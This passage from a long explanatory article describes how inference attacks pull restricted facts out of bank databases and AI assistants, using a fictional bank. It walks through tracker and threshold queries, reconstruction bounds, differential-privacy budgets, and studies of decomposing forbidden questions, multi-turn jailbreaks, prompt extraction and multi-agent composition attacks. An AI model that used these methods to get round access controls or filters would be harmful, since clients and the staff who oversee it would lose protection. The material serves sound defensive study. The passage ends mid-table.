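Northmere could raise the minimum group size from two to four, which would leave only groups of four, five and six. The Leeds subtraction would still work, because it uses a group of five and a group of four.

With a minimum of five, every permitted group would have exactly five members, and that subtraction would fail. But if the manager could describe any group she liked, she could pick six clients, including the lawyer, and ask for the total of each of the six possible groups of five. Each client appears in five of those groups, so adding the totals and dividing by five gives the total for all six clients. Subtracting the total for the group without the lawyer gives the lawyer's balance, so the database would still leak even though it would refuse almost every useful question.

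A questioner can also get around a minimum group size by adding other clients to a group that is too small. Hull has two clients, an engineer and a retired person. The manager cannot ask about the Hull clients who are not engineers, since there is only one, but she can add the three York clients to both groups in the subtraction. Clients in York or Hull hold £43 million, and the same group without the Hull engineer holds £36 million. The York balances cancel out when she subtracts, leaving the engineer's £7 million.

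### One tracker for every client

An individual tracker works for only one person, so the manager would need a new one for each client. Denning and colleagues also described a general tracker, a single group that works for everybody in the database.

Take the clients under 50 as the tracker *T*. There are five of them, and they hold £36 million. The five clients aged 50 or over hold £48 million. Adding the two figures gives the branch total of £84 million, even though the manager may not ask for it directly. She now adds the Leeds lawyer to each half:

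| Group | Clients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 5 | £36m |
| 50 or over | 5 | £48m |
| Under 50, or the Leeds lawyer | 6 | £48m |
| 50 or over, or the Leeds lawyer | 5 | £48m |

The lower two groups together include everyone once and the lawyer twice. Subtracting the branch total therefore leaves the lawyer's balance, since 48 + 48 − 84 = 12. For any target *C* that is too small to ask about,

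$$q(C)=q(C \text{ or } T)+q(C \text{ or not } T)-Q$$

where *Q* is the total for the whole database. If the manager already knew that the lawyer was over 50, she could get the same result by subtracting 36 from 48. With the formula, she does not need to know which half the lawyer belongs to. Once she has the branch total, any other client takes only two more questions.

The method always works if the tracker satisfies

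$$2k\le \text{count}(T)\le n-2k$$

For the branch, this means a tracker of between four and six clients, and five clients are under 50. A target too small to ask about has fewer than *k* members, so adding it to a group of at most *n* − 2*k* cannot exceed the upper limit. For the same reason, there must be at most *n* − 2*k* clients outside the tracker, so the tracker must have at least 2*k* members.

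In a large database, this condition is easy to meet. If a bank has 100,000 clients and refuses groups smaller than 100, any group of between 200 and 99,800 clients is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists if the database has at least 4*k* records and at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable types of people. They cite Schlörer's finding that more than 99% of possible groups will often be trackers if every value of each characteristic is equally common, so someone could find one by guessing.

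Individual trackers require a little more knowledge. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. A questioner who knew ten characteristics of one patient could find a tracker within 1,024 queries by trying every way of splitting those characteristics. Typing that many queries would be slow for a person but not for a software agent. At Northmere, the relationship manager needed to know only a city and a profession.

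### Finding a balance with yes-or-no questions

Northmere might respond by withdrawing totals and allowing only counts. A count contains no amounts of money, but someone can use it to answer a yes-or-no question about one client's balance.

A user could ask how many Leeds clients either are not lawyers or hold at least £8,388,608. The four who are not lawyers are counted whatever they hold, so the answer is five if the lawyer holds at least that much and four if not. Both group sizes are within the limits.

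Denning and colleagues described a slow version of this method, in which the questioner guesses a salary, asks whether it is right, and guesses again. A threshold works much faster because each answer can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. If the lawyer's balance is a whole number of pounds below £16,777,216, the search begins like this:

| Threshold | Count | Balance must be between |
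|---|---|---|
| £8,388,608 | 5 | £8,388,608 and £16,777,215 |
| £12,582,912 | 4 | £8,388,608 and £12,582,911 |
| £10,485,760 | 5 | £10,485,760 and £12,582,911 |
| £11,534,336 | 5 | £11,534,336 and £12,582,911 |
| £12,058,624 | 4 | £11,534,336 and £12,058,623 |

After *m* questions, the number of possible balances has fallen from 16,777,216 to

$$\frac{16{,}777{,}216}{2^{m}}$$

Since 2²⁴ is 16,777,216, the 24th answer leaves only one possible balance. One more question would cover balances up to £33.5 million. Someone who only needs an estimate could stop after 14 questions, which narrow the balance to a range of about £1,000.

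### Limiting which groups people may ask about

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep every record completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a person chooses, so a bank has to give up at least one of these.

Northmere could stop letting users choose their own groups. Suppose it sorts the ten clients into fixed blocks by city and releases only totals for whole blocks: £41 million for Leeds, £25 million for York and £18 million for Hull. No combination of these totals reveals a single client's balance. But the Hull block has only two clients, so a manager who knows one balance can subtract it from the total to get the other. Northmere also cannot add a second set of blocks by age or profession without creating overlaps. Denning and Schlorer considered the method very secure but said it could withhold many statistics that seldom cause harm.

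Agencies that publish statistical tables use a related technique. If a table of deposits by city and profession omits the figure for Leeds lawyers but includes every other Leeds figure and the Leeds total, readers can work out the missing figure by subtraction. The agency therefore also removes some harmless figures, until subtraction no longer works. Choosing which figures to remove takes a lot of work, and a bank whose records change daily would have to keep repeating it.

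Even a short, fixed list of totals may reveal facts about individuals. *DeSIA* (2025) describes an attack that infers such facts from statistics the data holder chose in advance. The attack strongly outperformed those that try to reconstruct the database first, and it was better at identifying the people most at risk.

A fixed list also removes much of the reason to have an assistant, which is to answer questions nobody planned for. Other defences check each new total against earlier ones. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to recognise dangerous sequences of questions. A bank can also let people choose their own groups but make the answers less exact.

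### Rounding

The simplest way to blur a total is to round it. Suppose Northmere rounds every total to the nearest £5 million. The total for the Leeds clients is now £40 million, and the total for those who are not lawyers is £30 million. Each figure could be off by up to £2.5 million, so the difference shows only that the lawyer holds between £5 million and £15 million.

The manager can narrow this range by comparing the totals for a different group with and without the lawyer. The under-50s plus the lawyer hold £48 million, which the database rounds to £50 million, and the under-50s alone hold £36 million, which it rounds to £35 million. These rounded totals put the lawyer's balance between £10 million and £20 million. The balance must lie within both this range and the earlier one, so it is between £10 million and £15 million. Using more groups could narrow it further.

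Rounded counts have a similar weakness. If the database rounds counts to the nearest five, four and five both become five, so the manager can't tell them apart with the threshold questions alone. But the manager can add the three York clients to the group. The true count is then seven or eight, which the database rounds to five or ten, so the rounded count shows the one-client difference.

Denning and Schlorer compared several ways to make rounding safer. A database can round up or down at random, which is harder to undo, though not impossible. It must then give the same answer each time a user repeats a question, or the user could average the replies. That is difficult if people can word the same question in many ways, as users of an AI assistant can. Controlled rounding chooses the rounded figures so that a table's rows and columns still add up. It suits published tables, but in 1983 it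 required too much computation to apply to each query.

They thought simple limits on groups, combined with simple rounding or noise, would be secure enough for many purposes. They did not have a general account of how much error a database needs, which two computer scientists supplied twenty years later.

### How much error prevents reconstruction

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how well someone could reconstruct an entire database from inaccurate answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the results in a form that fits a bank fairly closely. The questioner knows ordinary facts about everyone in the database and wants to learn one yes-or-no secret about each person. She can ask how many people in a group have the answer yes. The system adds an error to every count, and she knows how large that error can be.

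Suppose Northmere has 1,000 private clients nationwide, and about half of them hold more than £5 million, but which ones do is secret. Guessing by coin toss would be right for about 500 clients. Now suppose someone asks how many clients in each possible group hold more than £5 million, and each answer is wrong by at most 50, or 5% of all clients. Dinur and Nissim proved that she can use the answers to guess correctly for at least 800 clients.

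She does this by listing every possible set of 1,000 secrets and rejecting any set that does not fit the answers. If a candidate set is wrong about 201 clients, each mistake either calls a yes a no or calls a no a yes, so at least one type of mistake must account for 101 or more clients. For the group made up of exactly those clients, the candidate's count differs from the true count by at least 101. The released answer is within 50 of the true count, so it is at least 51 away from the candidate's count, and she can reject the candidate.

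She asks about every group, so she does not need to know in advance which one will rule out a bad candidate. The true set of secrets always fits the answers, so at least one candidate remains, and any remaining candidate is wrong about at most 200 clients. In general, if the error is at most α*n* for a database of *n* people, she can recover all but 4α*n* of the secrets.

Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved a result that requires far fewer questions. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, an attacker can recover almost all the secrets with a number of random questions roughly proportional to *n*. A computer can do the calculation efficiently by finding a number between 0 and 1 for each client such that all the totals fit the answers, then rounding each number to 0 or 1.

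The square root appears because mistakes partly cancel out. A random group contains about half of the clients that a bad candidate gets wrong, and some of those mistakes raise the candidate's count while others lower it. If the candidate is wrong about *d* clients, its count is typically off by around the square root of *d*. Much smaller errors in the reported counts cannot hide this discrepancy.

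To stop this efficient attack, the errors must therefore be at least on the order of the square root of *n*. That is about 32 for 1,000 clients, or 3.2% of the database, and about 1,000 for a million clients, or 0.1%. Large databases can give fairly accurate answers and still resist the attack, but small ones cannot. To stop an attacker with unlimited questions and computing power, the errors must be a fixed fraction of *n*, however large the database is.

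The results also apply to amounts of money, with somewhat different measures of error. The efficient attack can succeed even if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. Much less error is enough to protect individual records if people can ask only certain types of question, such as how many clients fall into each of several separate bands.

A system can prevent reconstruction of its whole database and still not be private. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system could answer every question from a random half of its records and scale up the results. Nobody could then reconstruct the whole database, because the answers leave out half of it, but they might reveal everything about the half that was used.

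Researchers have also carried out such attacks in practice. Some of the same authors reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. *DeSIA* lists attacks that exploited the limited size of the noise in another system, TableBuilder. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger demonstration, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

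### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers that other people see. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, define it by comparing two databases, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra person. A system *M* that gives randomised answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

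$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

The bank chooses the privacy parameter, ε (epsilon). With ε equal to 1, including the Leeds lawyer's record can raise or lower the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 2.7. If the manager thought there was an even chance that the lawyer was a client, the answer could raise her estimate to at most 73%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit holds no matter what else she knows, which matters in a bank because many of her colleagues are well informed.

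A common method adds random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person could change the answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1, but a total has no natural limit, so the bank must set one by capping balances. If Northmere counts any balance above £20 million as £20 million, the sensitivity of a total is £20 million.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is

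$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}=\sqrt{2}\times\frac{£20\text{m}}{1}\approx £28.3\text{m}$$

The noise does not depend on how many clients are in the group. This makes it devastating for a small group and trivial for a large one, as these figures show for clients with an average balance of £8.4 million:

| Clients in the total | True total | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
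| 10 | £84 million | 34% |
| 1,000 | £8.4 billion | 0.34% |
| 100,000 | £840 billion | 0.0034% |

Few banks have 100,000 clients that rich, but the percentages would be the same for ordinary customers with an average of £8,400 and a cap of £20,000.

At Harbour Street, the answer would be wrong by more than £20 million about 37% of the time, and the reported total for the ten clients would occasionally be negative. The Leeds subtraction would also fail, because the noise in the two totals would combine to give a standard deviation of £40 million, more than three times what the lawyer holds.

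Northmere could reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε, but it would need an ε of about 28 to bring the standard deviation for the branch total down to £1 million. The lawyer's record could then make an answer almost two trillion times as likely, so the guarantee would offer very little protection.

A bank must also decide whether the guarantee applies to each account or to each client. If a client has three accounts and the system treats each one as a separate person, an ε of 1 for each account becomes an ε of 3 for the client, and the limit rises from 2.7 to about 20. A vendor could still truthfully advertise this system as having an ε of 1 per account.

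NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess claims a vendor might make, such as that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

### How questions use up a privacy budget

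Noise protects a record less as people ask more questions. If the manager asks for the same total 100 times and the system adds fresh noise each time, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of only £2.8 million.

Differential privacy provides a way to keep track of this loss. Dwork and colleagues proved that the privacy parameters of successive answers add up, even when a person chooses each question in light of earlier replies:

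$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_m$$

The 100 answers have a combined ε of 100. To limit the combined ε, the bank sets a maximum, and the system stops answering before the total exceeds it. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this maximum to a budget that a system's designer must divide among different uses.

Suppose Northmere sets a budget of 1 and divides it equally among ten questions. Each answer has an ε of 0.1, and the noise in a total has a standard deviation of £283 million. That is more than three times the combined balance of the ten clients at Harbour Street, but still only 0.034% of the total for 100,000 clients with the same average balance.

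The budget also defeats the threshold search. If the manager spreads it over 24 counts, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 34, so she is unlikely to be able to tell a four from a five. The system only has to add up how much of the budget she has used, without recognising the search or guessing her intentions.

However, several employees can pool their answers, and their budgets then add up. If 50 managers each have a budget of 1, together they could obtain answers with a total ε of 50. A single budget for the whole bank would prevent this, but one department's routine reports could use it all up. Budgets also add up over time if they restart every month. A monthly budget of 1 becomes a total of 12 after a year, so a client whose balance has hardly changed has much weaker protection than the monthly figure suggests.

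More advanced accounting methods can give a smaller upper limit on the total privacy loss from a long series of questions, usually by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee. Even with these methods, a system cannot give unlimited accurate answers. Dwork and Roth explain that any method of protecting privacy fails if it gives overly accurate answers to too many questions, so research on differential privacy aims to postpone that failure as long as possible.

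### Staff who need exact figures

Many bank employees cannot use noisy figures. A relationship manager has to know whether a client's account can cover a £12 million payment, and a financial-crime investigator may need to match deposits with withdrawals to the pound. A figure with a typical error of £28 million would be useless to either of them, and even a smaller error would be unacceptable in most such work.

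Noise is meant to hide the effect of any one record, so it would hide the answer to a question about one client's balance. It would also serve no purpose when an employee's role already allows her to see the record. A bank therefore has to use the role check to decide who gets exact records, and add noise only to totals that include records the employee may not see.

*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) presents a system that combines the two. The system converts a written policy into database rules about who may receive what, and turns a plain-language question into a query. In one mode, it releases permitted data exactly and gives only a noisy count of the rest. In another, it gives a noisy count over the whole database but treats data the person may already see as public, which can reduce the noise needed. At Northmere, the manager would see her own clients' records exactly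 and receive only noisy figures about her colleagues' clients.

The amount of noise also depends on how the system writes the query. Two queries may give the same true answer but join different tables, and one person's record may affect many rows in the first and only a few in the second. PIMENTO searches for the correct query that needs the least noise, and it found one in 75.3% of cases. In the rest, its query was wrong or needed more noise than necessary. This adds another source of error for an assistant that already makes mistakes when turning questions into SQL, and an employee would find it hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad query or from ordinary noise.

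Its access rules also depend on the model translating the policy correctly. Sadia and colleagues report no leakage when the translation was correct, but the best models they tested scored 89% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken permissions. The translated policy is an ordinary database rule, so a person can check it before anyone uses it.

Differential privacy is also much harder to apply to documents than to tables. A bank can cap a balance at £20 million and calculate how much noise will hide it. A meeting note has no obvious equivalent, because information about one client may be spread over several sentences, appear in a paraphrase, or emerge only when someone combines the note with another document. Sadia and colleagues deal with this by first converting the text into database tables, which suits questions with numerical answers.

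## How ordinary answers combine into a restricted conclusion

Exact arithmetic revealed both the Lantern's debt and the Leeds lawyer's balance. Facts in documents rarely determine a conclusion so exactly. They usually make it more or less likely, and a person can become fairly sure of a restricted fact without being able to prove it.

### Guessing a takeover from three facts

Suppose the takeover that Northmere is keeping from its equity trader is a bid for Penhale Foods, a listed company with its head office in Norwich. The trader has no special reason to suspect this and puts the chance at 1%. Over two weeks he asks the assistant about published research and the staff calendar, both open to every employee. He learns that Northmere's analysts have published nothing on Penhale for five months, and that the merger team for food companies has cancelled its leave and booked a week in Norwich.

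Each fact could have an innocent explanation. An analyst may be ill, and Norwich has other companies. What matters is how much likelier each fact is if Penhale is a target than if it is not:

| Fact | Chance if a target | Chance if not | Ratio | Belief from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research for five months | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Cancelled leave | 50% | 10% | 5 | 4.8% |
| Week in Norwich | 20% | 2% | 10 | 9.2% |

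To combine the facts, the trader turns his 1% belief into odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies by each ratio:

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 8\times 5\times 10=\frac{400}{99}\approx 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of about 80%. No single fact would have taken him above 10%.

These percentages are invented, and a real trader would not write them down, but someone who knows how banks work might reason in a similar way. He would be wrong about one time in five, which is still accurate enough to trade on. The assistant did not need access to the merger files, so restricting them more tightly would not have helped.

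### When the facts are related

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the facts are independent once it is settled whether Penhale is a target. Among targets, cancelled leave must be no more common when the team is travelling than when it is not, and the same must hold among companies that are not targets. For the three facts *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃, and for *T* meaning either "target" or "not a target", the assumption is

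$$P(F_1,F_2,F_3\mid T)=P(F_1\mid T)\,P(F_2\mid T)\,P(F_3\mid T)$$

This is often false. Suppose the merger team always cancels leave before a long trip, whatever the trip is for. Once the trader knows about Norwich, the cancelled leave tells him nothing more, so including it counts the same evidence twice. The combined ratio is then 80 instead of 400, so his belief should be 45%.

A connection between facts can also make them more revealing. For example, when there is no takeover, the team might cancel leave mainly in December, when it rarely travels. Both facts together would then be harder to explain innocently. If the chance of seeing both without a takeover were 0.1%, instead of the 0.2% that independence implies, his belief in a takeover would rise to 89%.

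A bank therefore cannot score each answer in advance and multiply the scores, because it would have to know how the facts are related and what the trader believed before he asked.

### One answer, several answers and the mosaic effect

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, classifies leaks by the number of answers involved. A leak is inference from one answer if someone can deduce an unstated fact from a single reply, and composition if they must combine two or more replies to learn it.

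The mosaic effect is a broader idea from intelligence work that covers items from any source, including newspapers and gossip. In a 2005 abstract that appears in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, the legal scholar David Pozen describes how items of little use separately can form a mosaic "worth more than the sum of its parts". Securities lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for a rule about investment research. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) cites a 1951 case in which most of a classified order of battle, a list of a military force's units and their organisation, was reproduced from public sources alone.

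Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give a more exact test for composition. The conclusion must be sensitive, no single item may be enough to support it, and some combination of two or more items must be enough. The takeover example passes if "enough" means a belief above 50%, because even the two strongest facts reach only 45%. If Northmere would not tolerate even a 5% belief, the missing research alone is enough, and the case counts as inference from one answer.

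The number of answers needed also depends on what the person already knew. If the trader had noticed the missing research himself and heard about the cancelled leave at lunch, he would need only one answer from the assistant to go from 29% to 80%, and the bank's log would show only a harmless question about travel.

Sometimes the assistant combines the information itself. If it reads three permitted files and writes that Penhale is probably a takeover target, it discloses that conclusion directly to the user, although no file states it. Qiao and colleagues give the example of an assistant preparing an expense report. It connects a restaurant bill, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses, then tells the employee's manager that the employee may be looking for another job.

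Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases of this kind, each with an ordinary request and two to five tool results that the assistant needed to complete it. Six models completed 98.0% of the requests on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Instructions to protect privacy helped only slightly. These results show that a bank cannot rely on a model to notice when its own summary goes beyond the permitted files. Because the researchers built each case backwards from a sensitive conclusion, the 88.6% figure does not measure how often such disclosures occur in normal use.

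A single answer can also leak private information through hints. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that knew a secret about a user and had to reply to a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A reply might, for example, ask for a fridge for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. A second model read each reply and made three guesses at the secret. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the secret in less than 1% of cases, but the second model inferred it in 16% to 25%.

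Those rates count a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the secret away, so the rate for one reply would be lower. The researchers also subtracted the second model's correct guesses of the secret from replies written without it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a financial assistant instructed not to mention that its company is short of capital. The assistant's choice of words can still give a reader clues.

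In both studies the model knew the secret, so a gate that withheld the restricted document would prevent this kind of leak. But the trader's three answers would be the same whether or not the model had read the merger files.

### Forcing an answer and inferring a fact

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output. For each question *q* there is a set of forbidden answers, and the attack either gets one of them or fails:

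$$\text{score}(q,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is forbidden}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An inferential adversary tries to learn a forbidden fact, even if the model never states it. The adversary succeeds to the extent that it believes the fact more strongly afterwards. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) formalises a similar contest, in which someone tries to infer the answer to a yes-or-no question from a model's harmless replies.

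Security adversaries and inferential adversaries can both send many messages, so the number of messages does not distinguish them. In some jailbreaks, the user starts with innocent requests and escalates over many turns, but still aims to obtain a forbidden reply, which an output filter might catch. The trader would be a security adversary if he pressed the assistant for a week until it named Penhale, but he is an inferential adversary when he collects facts about research and travel.

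A bank can list the outputs it forbids and test whether anyone can extract them. Those tests are little help in detecting what a trader could infer from permitted answers, because the bank doesn't know what the trader already believes. In an experiment on hazardous scientific knowledge, Glukhov and colleagues found that splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones extracted more information from a filtered model than a common jailbreak did.

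### Measuring a leak in bits

Their measure of leakage compares the adversary's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

For the trader, this is

$$0.80\times\log_2\frac{0.80}{0.01}\approx 5.1\text{ bits}$$

The logarithm is the number of times his belief doubled, a little over six. Multiplying by the final belief gives less weight to changes that leave a person almost as ignorant as before. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the measure is 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second.

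The leakage from the trader's questions grows quickly as he goes on:

| What the trader knows | Belief | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No research for five months | 7.5% | 0.2 bits |
| Also the cancelled leave | 28.8% | 1.4 bits |
| Also the week in Norwich | 80.2% | 5.1 bits |

If Northmere measured each answer separately against his original 1% belief, it would get 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 bits, or 0.6 in total. A limit of 0.5 bits per answer would allow all three.

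The measure counts only movement towards the forbidden answer, so it would register no harmful leak if the trader became convinced that Penhale was not a target. That makes sense for the dangerous knowledge Glukhov and colleagues had in mind, but a bank may need a stricter measure, because reliable news that there is no deal is also valuable when the market is full of takeover rumours.

The larger difficulty is getting the two probabilities. Researchers who use a language model as the adversary can calculate the probability it assigns to each possible answer, but nobody can do this for a trader. A bank would have to assume a range of starting beliefs and plan for the worst of them.

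### Why limiting leakage makes answers less useful

Glukhov and colleagues then consider a system that keeps expected leakage below a cap, *c*, for any question and any starting belief on a chosen list. Their simplest design sometimes returns a blank. Let *w* be the largest expected leakage that any single question could cause. The system gives the model's real answer with probability

$$t=\min\left(\frac{c}{w},\,1\right)$$

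and otherwise returns nothing. A blank reveals nothing, because the system chooses it at random, so the expected leakage is at most *t* × *w*, which never exceeds the cap. A blank is also useless to an honest employee, so the expected usefulness of the system falls to *t* times what it was. If the worst question could leak 5 bits and Northmere allowed 0.5, the assistant would answer one question in ten.

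Several questions make this worse. For *k* questions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

$$\text{total expected leakage}\le kc+D$$

where *D* depends on how the answers are related. If *D* is zero and Northmere wants to keep the total for ten questions below 0.5 bits, each answer may leak only 0.05, and the assistant would answer one question in a hundred.

*D* matters when answers are revealing only as a set. Suppose a permitted notice gives the code name of a takeover project as Heron, and the expenses system shows that staff charge work on Penhale to Heron. The notice does not identify the company, and the expenses entry does not reveal a takeover because every client has a code. Together they reveal that Penhale is involved in a takeover, although each leaks very little by itself.

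The cap also has a weakness for a bank, because it limits only the average leakage over the answers the system might give. With the percentages in the takeover example, all three signs would appear together for only about one company in 2,000. The trader's questions therefore leak about 0.02 bits when averaged over everything he might have found, but 5.1 bits in Penhale's case.

Returning blanks at random is crude, and a cleverer method might lose less, but the paper proves a limit on every method that meets the cap. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only if what she wants to know is different from the forbidden fact, or if the answer points towards a permitted conclusion. At Northmere, the cap need not affect questions about the canteen or the overdraft policy. It would affect anyone with an honest reason to ask why research on Penhale had stopped, because the answer is useful to her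 for the same reason it is useful to the trader.

Current models seem to leak more information than being helpful requires. In *SNEAK* (2026), a model had to write a message that helped an ally identify a secret without revealing it to an outsider. More helpful messages generally leaked more. But people who did the same task also wrote very helpful messages and leaked substantially less than the models.

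### How many questions someone needs

A bank could instead limit the number of questions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, show that the number an adversary needs varies inversely with the information leaked by each answer. Suppose the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities, the adversary accepts a probability *e* of being wrong, and no answer leaks more than *I* bits on average. The number of questions, *N*, must satisfy

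$$N\ge\frac{(1-e)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

Suppose the trader knows that one of 1,024 listed companies is a target and wants to identify it with at most a 10% chance of error. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. He needs at least 8 questions if each answer leaks one bit, 16 if it leaks half a bit, and 80 if it leaks a tenth of a bit. The search for the Leeds lawyer's balance took 24 yes-or-no questions, which is consistent with the formula's minimum of 23.

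These bits are an average over all possible answers, so they are not comparable with the 5.1 bits in the takeover example, which describe one particular result. The paper also gives a shorter version of the bound, log₂(1/*e*) divided by *I*, but it can overstate the minimum number of questions. If one answer reveals a yes-or-no secret outright, it leaks one bit and the adversary needs no more questions. For an error of 0.1%, the shorter formula would still give a minimum of ten.

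The paper describes an efficient strategy that resembles the trader's reasoning. After each answer, the adversary adds the logarithm of that answer's likelihood ratio to a running total, and stops once the total is high enough. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The trader, who is 80% confident that Penhale is a target, could reach 95% with one more independent fact that is five times as likely if Penhale is a target as if it is not.

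Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relationship on seven models, using attacks meant to extract hidden instructions, break safety rules or recover deleted knowledge. For attackers who adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of questions needed. An attack took about a thousand questions when the attacker could see only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the probability of each word, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible.

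This is a good reason for a bank not to show staff an assistant's reasoning or word probabilities unless they need them. It is weaker support for a fixed quota of questions, because the experiments did not involve company records, and to set the quota a bank would have to know how much its most revealing answer leaks. Even if Northmere worked out that it takes 80 questions to reach a restricted conclusion, four traders with a quota of 20 each could ask them between them.

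### Combining answers from several agents

Many banks are building separate agents for separate departments. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether this kind of separation keeps information apart. In each of its 119 scenarios, every agent held one harmless table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might list purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. By questioning the agents in turn, an attacker could work out that a named customer was worried about his heart. The scenarios also included harmless conclusions that someone could reach in the same way.

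The attacker was always the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan. They varied the model behind the defending agents and the information those agents used to decide whether to answer. In each cell, the first figure is the share of sensitive conclusions the attacker failed to reach, and the second is the share of harmless ones it reached:

| How the defending agents decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
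|---|---|---|---|
| Each considers only its own table | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Each also has a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Each also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| All share their histories, and any one can block an answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The top-row results for Qwen and Gemini are worse than they look, because the attacker failed to reach harmless conclusions just as often as sensitive ones. There is no sign that these agents could tell the difference. A record of past questions made GPT-5 much better at blocking but did little for the other two. Even the best combination, Gemini with shared histories, got both halves of a matched pair right only 61.8% of the time.

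For a bank, the result means that splitting data between a loans agent and a personnel agent does not protect a fact that depends on both. But the attacker was given a working plan, so the test measures how well the agents resist someone who already knows what to ask, not how often an employee would discover such a plan. The tables also had matching keys, which made them much easier to join than hints in memos, and no role-based gate limited what the attacker could request.

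### Searches that reveal what an assistant has read

An assistant can also leak information through the questions it asks. Suppose Northmere's merger adviser asks her assistant to research a deal using both confidential files and the public web. The company that runs the search engine sees the series of queries the assistant sends. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,001 tasks, most of which needed both private company documents and web pages. In a typical task, the assistant needed the answer from one document to search for the next.

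A second model played the observer. It saw only the web queries, in order, and tried to work out private facts about the company. In one example, two queries about a grocer's online traffic in 2020 showed what the assistant was searching for, and a later query on a different subject included the figure 15%. The observer could conclude that the grocer's traffic had grown by 15%.

With a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model only to complete tasks raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. The researchers then trained it with a penalty for queries that revealed private information, either alone or combined with earlier queries. Leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model completed 58.1% of tasks. This version still searched more often than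 the original model, but named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. Telling the original model to protect privacy, without further training, reduced leakage to 25.5%.

A bank that trains an assistant for better results should therefore measure leakage again afterwards. The exact rates are less dependable, because the untrained model's leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the original observer and judge on 100 tasks, although the ranking of the three versions stayed the same. The documents came from only three fictional companies, and the observer saw every query for a task with no other traffic mixed in. The study concerns an outsider watching an assistant, so it does not show whether similar training would stop an assistant from answering the trader.

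### When nobody is trying to work anything out

Ogundoyin and Ikram found far less sign of accumulation in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026). They ran 485 workplace scenarios, 100 of them in finance, in which agents cooperated on a task for up to 20 turns. They ran each scenario twice, with a different secret value each time, and recorded when an agent first disclosed a protected value, either exactly or in paraphrase.

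Across the 970 conversations, there were 311 first disclosures in the agents' messages, visible reasoning and finished work:

| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 6.9 |

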